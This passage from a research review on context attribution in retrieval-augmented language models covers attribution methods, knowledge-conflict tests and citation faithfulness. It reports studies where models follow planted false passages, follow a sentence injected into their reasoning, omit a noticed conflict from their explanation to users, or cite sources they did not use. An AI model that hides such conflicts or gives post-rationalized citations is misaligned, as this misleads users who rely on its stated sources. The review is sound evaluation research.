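|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, prompted | Knowledge-grounded | 21.9% | 28.6% | 16.0% | 33.6% | 35.17 | 24.40 |
| Llama-2, fine-tuned | Knowledge-grounded | – | 39.4% | 13.8% | 46.8% | 7.63 | 4.38 |
| Mistral, prompted | Knowledge-grounded | – | 69.0% | 14.9% | 16.1% | 15.31 | 9.81 |
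| Mistral, fine-tuned | Knowledge-grounded | – | 65.6% | 11.0% | 23.5% | 8.67 | 5.17 |
| Llama-2, prompted | Task-oriented | 26.0% | 19.5% | 16.5% | 38.0% | 25.15 | 23.81 |
| Llama-2, fine-tuned | Task-oriented | – | 27.2% | 8.0% | 64.8% | 3.06 | 3.12 |
| Mistral, prompted | Task-oriented | 69.1% | 10.2% | 11.2% | 9.5% | 9.82 | 9.37 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | Task-oriented | – | 14.6% | 29.1% | 56.4% | 3.56 | 3.58 |

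In task-oriented dialogue, knowledge accounts for 64.8% of the attribution for fine-tuned Llama-2 but 9.5% for prompted Mistral. These shares are only weak evidence that prompted Mistral mostly ignored the documents.

Because the shares are adjusted for length, they measure the density of high-scoring tokens, not their number. Suppose a 20-token instruction contains 10 high-scoring tokens and a 200-token document contains 20. The densities are 50% and 10%, so the instruction gets 83% of the total even though the document has twice as many high-scoring tokens.

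The fine-tuned models also had no instruction in their prompts, which raises the other shares. Excluding the instruction's share and rescaling the rest raises prompted Llama-2's knowledge share in task-oriented dialogue from 38.0% to 51.4%, so the missing instruction accounts for about half of the apparent rise after fine-tuning. After rescaling, the knowledge share still rises with fine-tuning in all four comparisons, though Llama-2's rise in knowledge-grounded dialogue is only from 43.0% to 46.8%.

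Alghisi and colleagues don't say whether the scores come from prompts with gold or retrieved knowledge, or which baseline they used. The prompts with retrieved knowledge contained three documents, and in task-oriented dialogue the retriever often missed the right one, so a low share could mean that the model underused a useful document or that it rightly made little use of three useless ones.

Attribution shares can be checked against the perplexity gains from gold knowledge, which are measured by actually adding the document. In knowledge-grounded dialogue, prompted Mistral attributes only 16.1% to knowledge, yet gold knowledge cuts its perplexity by 36%, from 15.3 to 9.8. Prompted Llama-2 has twice the knowledge share, but its perplexity falls slightly less (31%). The two highest knowledge shares in the table belong to fine-tuned models whose perplexity didn't improve. Across the eight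 rows, the rank correlation between knowledge share and the relative fall in perplexity is −0.38. This is too little data to establish a negative relationship, but it doesn't support a positive one.

This comparison is a slightly unfair test of the attribution scores, because a document can influence a reply without improving it. The fine-tuned models had also already seen most of the task-oriented knowledge in training. Copying, measured by Knowledge F1 (a reply's word overlap with the document), is a better test. On turns whose documents were new at test time, gold documents raised Knowledge F1 from 11.9 to 28.8 for prompted Mistral and from 12.4 to 23.8 for prompted Llama-2. Mistral's replies drew more on the document, although its knowledge share is a quarter of Llama-2's. If the attribution scores were computed with retrieved documents, they don't conflict with the Knowledge F1 results,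 but they also can't show how the models used gold knowledge.

Mistral's low knowledge shares may partly reflect prompt order. In knowledge-grounded dialogue, the topic came first and had a share of 66% to 69%. In task-oriented dialogue, the instruction, which normally comes first, had a share of 69%. This resembles the excess weight on early tokens in *Jacobian Scopes*. Topics are also very short, so a few high-scoring tokens can give them a large share.

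The history shares are also puzzling. Fine-tuning halved Llama-2's history share in task-oriented dialogue, but raters found that its replies with gold documents referred to the conversation much more often.

### MIRAGE

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents MIRAGE, a method that first finds the words in an answer that depend on the documents and then looks for the sources of those words.

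For each token of the answer, MIRAGE compares the model's predictions with and without the documents, keeping the question and the earlier part of the answer the same. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over every token *v* that the model could have written next:

$$m_i = \sum_v P_{\text{ctx}}(v)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(v)}{P_{\text{no ctx}}(v)}$$

A token counts as context-sensitive if its score is at least one standard deviation above the average for the answer. MIRAGE then finds the token $y'_i$ that the model would have written without the documents. It scores each context token $c_j$ by how strongly its embedding affects the choice between the two:

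$$a_{ij} = \bigl\lVert \nabla_{c_j}\bigl(p(y_i) - p(y'_i)\bigr) \bigr\rVert$$

In one example, the model writes "smaller" with the documents and "PC" without them, and gradient attribution traces this difference to the word "few" in the first document. MIRAGE keeps either the top three context tokens or the top 5%, and cites the documents that contain them.

Comparing the full prompt with one that has no documents avoids the problem of duplicates, since every copy disappears at once. But tracing the source relies on ordinary gradients at the full prompt, where duplicates can hide each other's influence. The threshold is also a problem when every word of an answer depends heavily on the documents, because only the words with the very highest scores pass.

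Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with human labels on 1,144 answers in five languages. It agreed with the annotators 83.4% of the time, or 86.7% with a threshold set using 142 labelled examples. A separate 11-billion-parameter model that judges whether a document implies the answer agreed 84.2% of the time when it received English translations and 68.0% when it didn't.

The annotators marked whether each document supports the answer, so the test measures that support, not whether the model used the document to produce the answer. Qi and colleagues say they weren't trying to establish which method is most faithful.

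An example about library alarms raises the same issue. Zephyr, a 7B model, wrote that entering a code on the keypad prevents false alarms. One document explained that entering the code stops the siren after someone sets it off by accident. Zephyr cited this document, and the 11B model classified it as support, but MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count MIRAGE's result as a success because the document doesn't support the claim. But Zephyr may well have misread the document. If so, the document contributed to the mistake, and a contributive method should have cited it. Removing the document and checking whether the sentence became less likely would have helped to settle this.

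On long answers from the ELI5 dataset, with the 11B model as the judge, MIRAGE's citations scored an F1 of 45.6 for Zephyr, against 30.6 for the citations Zephyr wrote itself. For Llama 2, F1 rose only from 26.0 to 27.6, and precision fell from 37.9 to 26.2. MIRAGE needs two ordinary runs of the model plus a backward pass for each context-sensitive token, so long answers can take a lot of computation. Qi and colleagues tested no model larger than 7B.

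### Attention heads that copy from the prompt

Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and feed-forward layers. Each attention layer contains many heads, and each head moves information from some positions in the text to others. A head's attention weights give the proportion that comes from each position. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, and researchers think these layers store much of the model's factual knowledge.

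If a head attends strongly to one passage while the model writes the answer, that passage looks like the source. To identify heads that copy, researchers hide a sentence with the answer in a long irrelevant text. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) describes the usual score:

$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{\text{answer tokens that the head copies}}{\text{all tokens in the answer}}$$

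An attention head copies a token if, when the model writes that token, the head attends most to the same token in a sentence hidden in the input. These retrieval heads make up less than 5% of all heads, according to *DySCO* (2026). A score based on copying can miss heads that help the model paraphrase a passage or reason about it.

Other criteria pick out different heads. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) identifies "contextual heads", which control how much attention the model gives to relevant text. In Llama 3.2 3B, only five of the top 20 contextual heads were also top 20 retrieval heads. *AttnComp* (2025) found that some heads in the middle layers of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters attended more to relevant evidence. When the supplied text was less relevant, more attention went to its first token.

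Attention alone doesn't show that a head affects the answer. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) instead used a method that works backward from the output and divides credit for it among the model's parts. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on passages in which a false answer replaced the true one. For each head, they took its contribution when the model gave the passage's false answer and subtracted its contribution when the model gave the true answer with no passage. They named the 100 heads with the highest differences "in-context heads" and the 100 with the lowest "parametric heads".

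Switching off 20 of the heads that should matter in a given setting lowered recall (the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the reply) by 14% to 64%. Switching off all 100 lowered it by 44% to 69%, while switching off random heads made almost no difference. Switching off heads chosen on one dataset had similar effects on another, so the result isn't limited to the questions used to find them. Switching off 20 in-context heads did about as much damage as switching off 100 heads chosen by attention weights, which suggests that attention weights are a poor guide to which heads matter.

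The in-context and parametric heads aren't fully separate. Removing the parametric heads barely affected answers based on passages, and slightly increased how often the model followed a false passage. But removing the in-context heads also made the model worse at answering from memory. Kahardipraja and colleagues suggest that the in-context heads process the question as well as the documents. They divided some of these heads into task heads, which interpret the question, and retrieval heads, which copy the answer. The table shows how often changing each type of head produced a particular behaviour.

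| Heads changed | What the researchers did | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Gemma 2 | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Copied their output from a prompt with a question into one without it | 94.8% | 88.5% | 88.0% | 8–18% |
| Parametric | Copied their output from a prompt about one person into a question about another | 38.8% | 44.0% | 34.8% | 7–13% |
| Retrieval | Raised their attention to a poem title hidden in the text | 93.5% | 97.0% | 87.4% | 4–16% |

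For example, Kahardipraja and colleagues could make the model answer "physicist" to a question about Mike Tyson's occupation by inserting the output of the parametric heads from a prompt about Albert Einstein. This shows that the heads can carry a remembered fact. The lower success rates for parametric heads suggest that other parts of the model also carry such facts, but the study covered only attention heads.

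Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, tested which attention heads and feed-forward layers models use to answer questions. They ran each model on a normal prompt and a corrupted one, then copied the activations of individual components from the corrupted run into the normal one. A component mattered if this made the original answer much less likely. When the model answered from the passage, about ten attention heads accounted for most of the effect. Answers from memory depended on more than 30 heads and also on feed-forward layers.

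Basu and colleagues could also switch a model from answering from memory to answering from the passage. They used 1,000 questions with passages in which an implausible token replaced the answer. For instance, when a passage said that the Space Needle is in "-", the model would ignore it and answer "Seattle". When the researchers raised attention to the replacement in a few layers, the model answered from the passage for 92% of the questions. Replacing the outputs of the feed-forward layers most important for memory with average values did so for 68%. These results are good evidence that using memory and using the passage depend on different parts of the model, although such strange passages are very different from ordinary search results.

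### ARC-JSD

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, start from a removal test and use it to find the parts of the model that respond to a sentence. Their method, ARC-JSD, removes one sentence at a time and compares the model's predictions for each answer token before and after. If *P* and *Q* are the two sets of probabilities and *M* is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

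$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

The sentence's score is the sum over the answer's tokens. At each position, leave-one-out uses only the probability of the token the model wrote, whereas ARC-JSD uses the probabilities of all possible tokens.

On MuSiQue, ARC-JSD's top sentence matched a gold sentence about 10.7% more often, on average, than the other methods' top sentences did, including those of MIRAGE and ContextCite. MuSiQue contexts average 94 sentences, so ARC-JSD needs about 95 runs per answer, compared with 32 or 256 for ContextCite, depending on the setting. As with MIRAGE, the comparison with gold labels measures corroboration.

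ARC-JSD has the same problem with duplicates. For a question about the birth date of a member of the band Ratata, the sentence giving Mauro Scocco's birth date received nearly all the credit. The sentence saying that Scocco fronted Ratata scored less than 1% as much, even though the question can't be answered without that link. Another sentence also connected Scocco with the band, so removing either one alone probably made little difference.

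To find the parts of the model involved, Li and colleagues removed the top sentence and measured how much the output of each head and feed-forward layer changed. The most affected heads were largely in the higher layers. Kahardipraja and colleagues likewise found that the model copies the answer in later layers, after the middle layers have processed the question.

The interventions on these parts give weaker evidence than those in the *Atlas*. Masking the ten most affected heads changed the output by 2.23 on the JSD scale, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads, but the random results varied widely (±0.76). Li and colleagues also partly turned down the top five heads and feed-forward layers in Qwen2 7B when these were pushing the output away from the final answer. On 200 HotpotQA questions, the share of answers that contradicted the reference despite having the right evidence fell from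 13.4% to 8.2%. Turning down random parts gave 12.7% and made the answers less accurate overall. The drop to 8.2% is promising, but it amounts to about 10 answers, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time if the two runs were independent samples. Li and colleagues also compare ARC-JSD's ranking of layers with a second measure, but they report correlations above 6, which is impossible.

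### Where internal evidence and removal disagree

Basu and colleagues' attribution method, AttnAttrib, uses one attention head and cites the text that the head attends to most as the model writes. It needs no extra runs of the model, and its citations matched gold evidence better than those from several alternatives, including gradients and asking the model for its source. On long answers, removing the sentences AttnAttrib chose also lowered the answer's probability more than removing those chosen by other methods, so attribution by attention and attribution by removal often agree.

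They disagree when the model answers from memory. In the Space Needle example, the head still attended to the "-" in the passage while the model answered "Seattle". The passage no longer contained "Seattle", so it can't have supplied the answer, but AttnAttrib would still cite it. The head seems to find where the answer should be, whether or not the model uses the text there.

Kahardipraja and colleagues reduce this problem by first checking whether the answer came from the prompt. They trained a simple classifier on the output of the retrieval heads. It distinguished between answers from the passage and answers from memory with an AUC of 94% to 98%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. For answers from the passage, the heads' attention pointed to the right token 84% to 97% of the time. These tests used passages with false answers, which make it easy to tell where an answer came from.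 Real passages usually agree with the model's memory, and when they do, there is no reliable label to test the classifier against.

When the retrieved text contains duplicates, internal evidence can help identify which copy the model used, even if removing that copy wouldn't change the answer. If the retrieval heads attend almost entirely to copy A, for example, the model probably took the fact from A. This is hard to confirm, because if a researcher blocks the heads from attending to A, the model may switch to copy B.

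Internal evidence can also help when removing any one sentence or passage has little effect on the model's output. Li and colleagues suggest that if every sentence has a very low ARC-JSD score, the model answered from memory or the passages were irrelevant. Duplicate passages would also produce low scores. Attention heads that attend to the same fact in two passages would point to duplicates. The Space Needle example shows that attention alone isn't enough evidence, but a researcher can use it to choose which passages to remove together.

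## Tests that separate a passage from what the model already knows

If a model learned a fact in training, it can still draw on its memory after the passage containing that fact is removed from the prompt, so a removal test may find almost no effect. Researchers can get around this either by changing the passage so that it disagrees with the model's memory, or by changing what the model knows and leaving the passage alone.

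### Random passages in place of retrieved ones

*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) describes an early test on a system that had just set a record on a public leaderboard. The system answered questions from ELI5, a set of Reddit questions that call for paragraph-long answers, by giving a fine-tuned model with 486 million parameters seven retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs. For the test, the researchers gave the same model seven random Wikipedia paragraphs for each question instead.

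Replacing the retrieved paragraphs with random ones hardly changed the quality of the answers. ROUGE-L fell from 24.42 to 24.20. Volunteers also compared pairs of answers in two versions of the test. Leaving out ties, they preferred the answer based on retrieved paragraphs 130 times and the one based on random paragraphs 127 times. They could tell good answers from bad ones, since they preferred human answers to the system's by more than four to one.

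When the prompt contained random paragraphs, the model's answers shared 51.2% of their words with the retrieved paragraphs, which were not in the prompt. When the prompt contained the retrieved paragraphs, the answers shared 52.3%. Word overlap with a passage is therefore poor evidence that the model used it.

The researchers suggest two reasons for the result. In a sample of 300 test questions, 81% had a paraphrase in the training data, so the model could have already learned many of the answers. The human answers in the training data also had little in common with the retrieved paragraphs, so training did little to teach the model to use them.

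Jain and Vedam (2026) got a very different result with short factual questions. In *CUE-R*, they gave models five passages for each HotpotQA question and then removed, replaced or duplicated one of them.

| Change to the prompt | Qwen3 8B, correct | GPT-5.2, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 69% |
| One passage removed | 28.5% | 48% |
| One passage replaced | 27.0% | 49% |
| One passage duplicated | 58.5% | 67% |
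| All passages removed (separate run) | 22.0% | – |

Replacing a passage did about as much damage as removing it, so the harm came from losing the original text. In a smaller run with Qwen3, accuracy was 35.4% whether the replacement was random, similar to the question or similar to the passage it replaced. The random passages were probably not very random, because HotpotQA supplies a short list of candidate paragraphs for each question. But with older models, Mazuryk and colleagues found that a single passage that resembled the gold one but lacked the answer sharply lowered accuracy, while random passages did no harm as long as the gold passage was next to the question.

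These figures overstate how much a typical passage matters, because Jain and Vedam chose a passage that the model's output identified as used, preferably one from a gold article. They may also understate how much the model depended on the documents as a whole. On 51 questions with two gold passages in the prompt, removing one lowered F1 by about 0.2 and removing both lowered it by 0.49.

### Passages that contradict the model

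Researchers can replace a passage with random text to test whether the model needs it, or use a passage that contradicts the model's own answer to test whether the model will follow it. For the second test, the researcher asks the question without documents, records the answer, and then edits a passage to support a different answer. Suppose a model answers "Sauron" from memory, and the edited passage says that Sala Baker played "the villain Vordan", an invented name. If the model now answers "Vordan", the name must have come from the passage.

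If the model's answer changes to match the edited passage, this proves that the passage controlled that answer, but the model may still have produced "Sauron" from memory when given the original passage, since the two agreed. If the model still answers "Sauron" after the edit, it may not have used the edited passage at all, or it may have processed the passage without adopting its answer.

In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) altered the evidence for 2,250 questions and claims in four ways. The table shows the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also wrote the alterations.

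| Alteration | No documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped names or other entities | 43.7% | 58.4% |
| Logical contradiction | 40.7% | 56.0% |
| Changed times | 50.0% | 68.8% |
| Distracting evidence | 44.4% | 68.8% |
| Average | 44.7% | 63.0% |

Gemini scored 84.9% with the original documents and 63.0% with the altered ones. The alterations turned a right answer into a wrong one for at least 22% of the questions, which is good evidence that the documents influenced those answers. But the model did 18 points better with altered documents than with none. Chen and colleagues suggest that many alterations changed one statement and left other evidence for the right answer in place. A correct answer could have come from the rest of the text, so the 63.0% doesn't measure how often the model resisted a false document.

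A harsher test used 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, and supplied the misconception as the only evidence. Gemini's accuracy was 15.0%. The share of answers that the misconception caused is unknown, because these questions were not also tested without documents and the other 85% includes refusals and vague answers. The share was probably large, since a 2025 model is unlikely to score this low without documents.

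Three Claude models from 2025 and 2026 scored 76.0% to 79.4% on the altered documents. This doesn't show that they are harder to mislead, because Chen and colleagues report no scores for Claude with the original documents or with no documents, and text written by Gemini may be more likely to mislead Gemini than other models.

Chen and colleagues also had the models write out the document's answer and their own answer, compare them, and resolve any conflict. This raised Gemini's accuracy on altered documents to 78.1% but lowered it on the originals to 67.2%. They then inserted a sentence into the written reasoning stating that there was no conflict and that the model would trust the context completely. Gemini's accuracy on altered documents fell to 28.0%, while Claude's barely changed. A model's written account of how it chose between sources may therefore have little to do with its answer.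 But the inserted sentence is also partly an instruction, so Gemini may have just followed it.

### The same conflict under different instructions

How often a model follows a false passage depends heavily on the rest of the prompt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 facts about films, books and similar subjects. Each false passage was a single confident sentence that, for example, named the wrong director.

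When the prompt contained only this sentence and the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models had given their own answer earlier in the conversation, Claude followed the sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge, the rate of false answers fell to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model.

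The models may have followed the sentence so often because they treated it as part of the task. Someone who writes a statement and then asks about it may well want an answer based on it. Lack of knowledge is a weaker explanation, since four of the five models still followed at least 94% of false sentences about the most popular subjects. Popularity mattered more once a model had committed to an answer. Llama 4 Maverick then followed 84.6% of false sentences about obscure subjects and 53.8% of those about popular subjects.

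Jeripity Venkata also suggests that two earlier studies disagree because they built their passages differently. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped a name and left the rest of the passage unchanged, so it still described the original person or place. They found that models kept their own answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and found that models followed the passage about 96% of the time. This explanation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata's experiments used only single sentences and so didn't test it.

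Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five models on facts they already knew. They kept only questions on psychology, economics and health that all five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. A language model then wrote a document arguing for a plausible wrong answer to each question. The models chose the document's answer in most cases. They also did so on one of two older datasets of knowledge conflicts, but usually not on the other, FaithEval, whose claims are more obviously false.

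Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict between the document and what the model already knew. Models that mentioned it were much more likely to keep their own answer, though some pointed it out and followed the document anyway. Gemini and the two open-weight models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation to the user. A model can therefore follow an incorrect document even though it knows the correct answer, and readers usually can't tell from the response.

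In *IRB* (2026), when retrieval failed, models tended to rely on their own knowledge if it included the correct answer. This looks like the opposite result, but retrieval counted as correct only if the top five results included all the gold documents. Failed retrievals therefore probably returned mostly irrelevant or incomplete documents, not false ones. Documents that don't offer a different answer are less likely to make a model abandon its own.

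### Artificial and real conflicts

Real search results rarely contradict a model as neatly as these passages do. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) built the DRUID dataset from claims that professional fact-checkers had assessed. They used ordinary search engines to collect web pages about each claim, and annotators marked whether each extract supported or refuted the claim. Half of the extracts took no clear position or had too little information to settle the claim.

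To count conflicts, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B about each claim without showing it the evidence, then compared its answer with the evidence. Its answers conflicted with 97.4% of the supporting evidence in CounterFact, a dataset of edited facts, and with 71.2% of the refuting evidence in ConflictQA, which uses passages written by language models. The rate for supporting evidence in DRUID was still high, at 58.1%, and leaves out extracts with no clear position. If a model tends to call unfamiliar claims false, its answers would also conflict with much of the supporting evidence, whatever it knew about the subject.

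Hagström and colleagues then measured how far the evidence moved the model. If *p* is the probability of an answer without evidence and *p′* is its probability with evidence, the change as a share of the largest possible change is

$$\Delta = \begin{cases}\dfrac{p'-p}{1-p} & \text{if } p' \ge p\\[2ex] \dfrac{p'-p}{p} & \text{if } p' < p\end{cases}$$

They calculated this for "true", "false" and "none", reversed the sign for answers that the evidence should make less likely, and averaged the three. A score of 1 means the model moved as far as it could towards the evidence, and a negative score means it moved away.

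On the artificial datasets, the models moved further towards supporting evidence than they did on DRUID, and they often moved away from refuting evidence, which rarely happened on DRUID. The experiments covered only Llama 3.1 8B and the older Pythia 6.9B, and fact-checking differs from ordinary question answering. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a figure like 99% as an estimate of how often a deployed system would repeat a false search result.

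### Teaching the model what the passages say

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) kept the passages the same and fine-tuned the model on a collection of documents, so that some passages in its prompts repeated what it had learned. They compared attribution scores before and after fine-tuning.

Their dataset contains 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. For each question, they took three passages from the fine-tuning documents and three from a separate collection that the model had not seen in fine-tuning. An embedding search found ten candidates in each collection, and GPT-4o picked the three most relevant from each. GPT-4o then combined the six passages, in random order, into one readable document, and the researchers recorded the source of each passage.

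Fine-tuning raised the models' accuracy without documents from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B. Trinh and colleagues then ran ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley on both the original and fine-tuned models. The first three methods remove passages, while TokenShapley compares the model's internal representations of the answer and the context.

To compare the two rankings of the six passages, they used rank-biased overlap. Let $A_d$ be the share of passages that the rankings have in common among their top *d*. Then

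$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-\rho)\sum_{d \ge 1}\rho^{\,d-1}A_d$$

Identical rankings score 1. Trinh and colleagues set ρ to 0.5, which gives agreement on the top passage half of the total weight.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

These scores are even lower than they look, because two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.32 on average. For AttriBoT and TracLLM on the 8B models, the ranking before fine-tuning barely predicted the ranking afterwards.

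But the experiment doesn't show that the new knowledge caused the change. Any fine-tuning might change the rankings, and Trinh and colleagues describe no control fine-tuned on unrelated text. The passages also overlap in content, so tiny differences in score can change their order. With Qwen3 32B, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest alone gave the full gain in accuracy from the document. Yet removing them lost only 44% of that gain, so the other three could supply more than half of it.

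The size of the scores is more informative than their order. After fine-tuning, scores from the three removal methods fell, while TokenShapley's changed only slightly. One would expect this if the models relied less on the passages.

### Can the scores identify the source?

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish passages in the fine-tuning documents from other passages. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, they labelled a passage as a source of new information if it received at least an equal share of the total score, and as already known if it received less. For the other two methods, they also considered how well the model could answer without documents. The best result, from TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B, was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

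This test was close to impossible to pass because it included only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without documents and the original model got wrong. The fine-tuned model therefore didn't need any of the six passages, including the three it had never seen. A passage can also score low because it is irrelevant, whether or not the model has seen it. The result is good evidence against using contribution scores to identify where knowledge came from, but it doesn't show that the methods measure contribution badly.

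The labels are also uncertain. The original models answered 42% and 54% of the questions correctly, well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so they may have learned some of the "new" information in pretraining. Trinh and colleagues also say this test's questions and answers came from the training data. If the fine-tuning included them, the models could have memorized the answers without learning much from the passages.

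Fine-tuning is an imperfect substitute for pretraining. Trinh and colleagues used it to control what the model learned, since developers seldom publish their pretraining data. They trained a small set of added weights for three passes over the documents, whereas pretraining may expose a model to a common fact thousands of times in different wordings.

A fact learned in only one wording can be hard to recall in another. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), a model recalled facts 99.7% of the time when the request had the same form as the training sentences, and never when the request was in the form of a list. Replacing one of the model's internal states with the state from the familiar form raised accuracy on the list requests to 96.3%, so the facts were already in the weights. A fine-tuned model might therefore still need a passage to recall something it has learned.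 Experiments like this one may also not predict scores on facts learned in pretraining.

### Is a low score a mistake?

Trinh and colleagues argue that a passage that supports the answer should keep its high score even when the model already knows what it says. Otherwise, they warn, a system might discard evidence that a reader needs to check the answer. In their example, a passage from the documentation for an old version of pandas, a programming library, correctly describes a command but scores low because the model already remembers the command.

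An invented example shows what happens to the score. The figures are the probability that the model gives the correct answer.

| | Model that hasn't learned the fact | Model that has learned the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Without the passage | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| With the passage | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The passage raises the answer's probability by 0.80 for the model that hasn't learned the fact, and its leave-one-out score is 2.2. For the model that has learned the fact, the passage raises the probability only from 0.85 to 0.90, and the score is 0.06. The passage supports the answer equally well in both cases.

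If attribution means the causal effect of having the passage in the prompt, the low score of 0.06 is right, because the second model would almost certainly have given the same answer without the passage. A score that stayed at 2.2 would be wrong. If attribution means support for the answer, 0.06 is wrong, but a removal test is also the wrong method because it doesn't measure support. Trinh and colleagues say they adopt the contributive definition, yet they expect scores to stay the same when the model's knowledge changes. By Worledge and colleagues' definitions, that is a property of corroboration, not contribution.

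There is a better argument for giving the passage more credit. Memory and the passage are two sources of the same fact, and removal methods give too little credit to duplicates. If the first model in the table stands in for the second with its memory removed, the Shapley formula can divide the credit between them:

$$\phi_{\text{passage}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.90-0.10)+(0.90-0.85)\bigr] = 0.425$$

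$$\phi_{\text{memory}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.85-0.10)+(0.90-0.90)\bigr] = 0.375$$

On this view, the passage gets slightly more than half the credit, although removing it changes the probability by only 0.05. The calculation requires a version of the model that lacks only this fact, which nobody has for a commercial system. Fine-tuning experiments come close, because the original model can serve as that version, but fine-tuning also changes other things in the model.

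The model that knows the fact might still follow a false version of the passage nearly every time, as the models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment did. Removing the passage would then have a very small effect, while altering it would have a very large one. Both results could be correct, because the model may follow a passage it does not need.

None of these tests shows which source the model actually used when both gave the same answer. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, looked for a trace of this inside the model. They asked four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters simple questions, such as the capital of France, with a one-sentence document that was either relevant or irrelevant. The models answered "Paris" in both cases. When asked for their source, they named the document if it was relevant and their own knowledge if it was not. (The researchers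 left out the few runs that didn't follow this pattern.)

After the model had answered, the researchers replaced the document and then asked for the source. Replacing the document never changed the source the model named. Next, they kept the document but copied in the stored intermediate results for the question and answer from a run with the other kind of document. The model then named the source from that other run every time, although the words of the question and answer were identical. Answering with a relevant document had therefore left a different internal state from answering with an irrelevant one.

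The difference may show that the model took "Paris" from the document, or only that it detected a document containing the answer. Afendulev and colleagues say that their experiments don't separate these two possibilities. Adjusting the same internal state while the model was answering sometimes changed which source supplied the answer. This suggests that the state is connected to actual use of the document, but the effect was weaker and depended on the prompt.

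## Whether the model's citations match the passages it used

Few products show attribution scores, but most show citations, which are usually numbers that the model writes after its sentences. Readers are likely to assume that a cited passage supports the sentence and that the model used the passage to write it. They can check the support by reading the passage, but testing whether the model used it takes an experiment.

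### Correct and faithful citations

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) call a citation correct if the cited passage supports the claim, and faithful if the passage also had a causal effect on the claim.

In their example, a user asks for the capital of Germany. One passage in the prompt names Berlin as the capital, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin".

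| Source of the answer | Model cites the passage about the capital | Model cites the passage about nightlife |
|---|---|---|
| The passage about the capital | Correct and faithful | Incorrect |
| The model's memory | Correct but unfaithful | Incorrect |

The correct citation looks the same in both rows. Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then finds a passage to match. This can happen easily because a model writes from left to right. If the citation comes after the word "Berlin", the model has already written the answer when it picks a passage to fit, and one that merely mentions Berlin may be enough.

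Some systems post-rationalize by design. They have the model write an answer without citations and then search for a passage to support each sentence. Even when these citations are correct, they can't show where the answer came from.

A citation to a passage the model didn't use can still be useful if the passage supports the answer, because readers can check the answer against it. Wallat and colleagues argue that this isn't enough in law or medicine, where documents are complex and a simple check may miss something. Readers there may trust an answer because they trust the cited source, and that trust is misplaced if the model never used the source.

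### Planting a phrase in another passage

Wallat and colleagues reason that if adding irrelevant text to the prompt doesn't change the answer, it shouldn't change a faithful citation either. They tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model answered 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, each with five Wikipedia passages.

The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited, typically about four tokens long, added it to a different passage and asked the question again. In one case, the model had answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. When the researchers added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited that passage alongside its original sources.

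| Passage that received the phrase | Trials | Statement reappeared | Model cited the altered passage | Share of reappearing statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues summarize this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. The 57% is the share of altered passages that the model cited in the most susceptible group, so it doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. It also excludes trials in which the model worded its answer differently, and the share falls to 39% when all 702 trials are counted.

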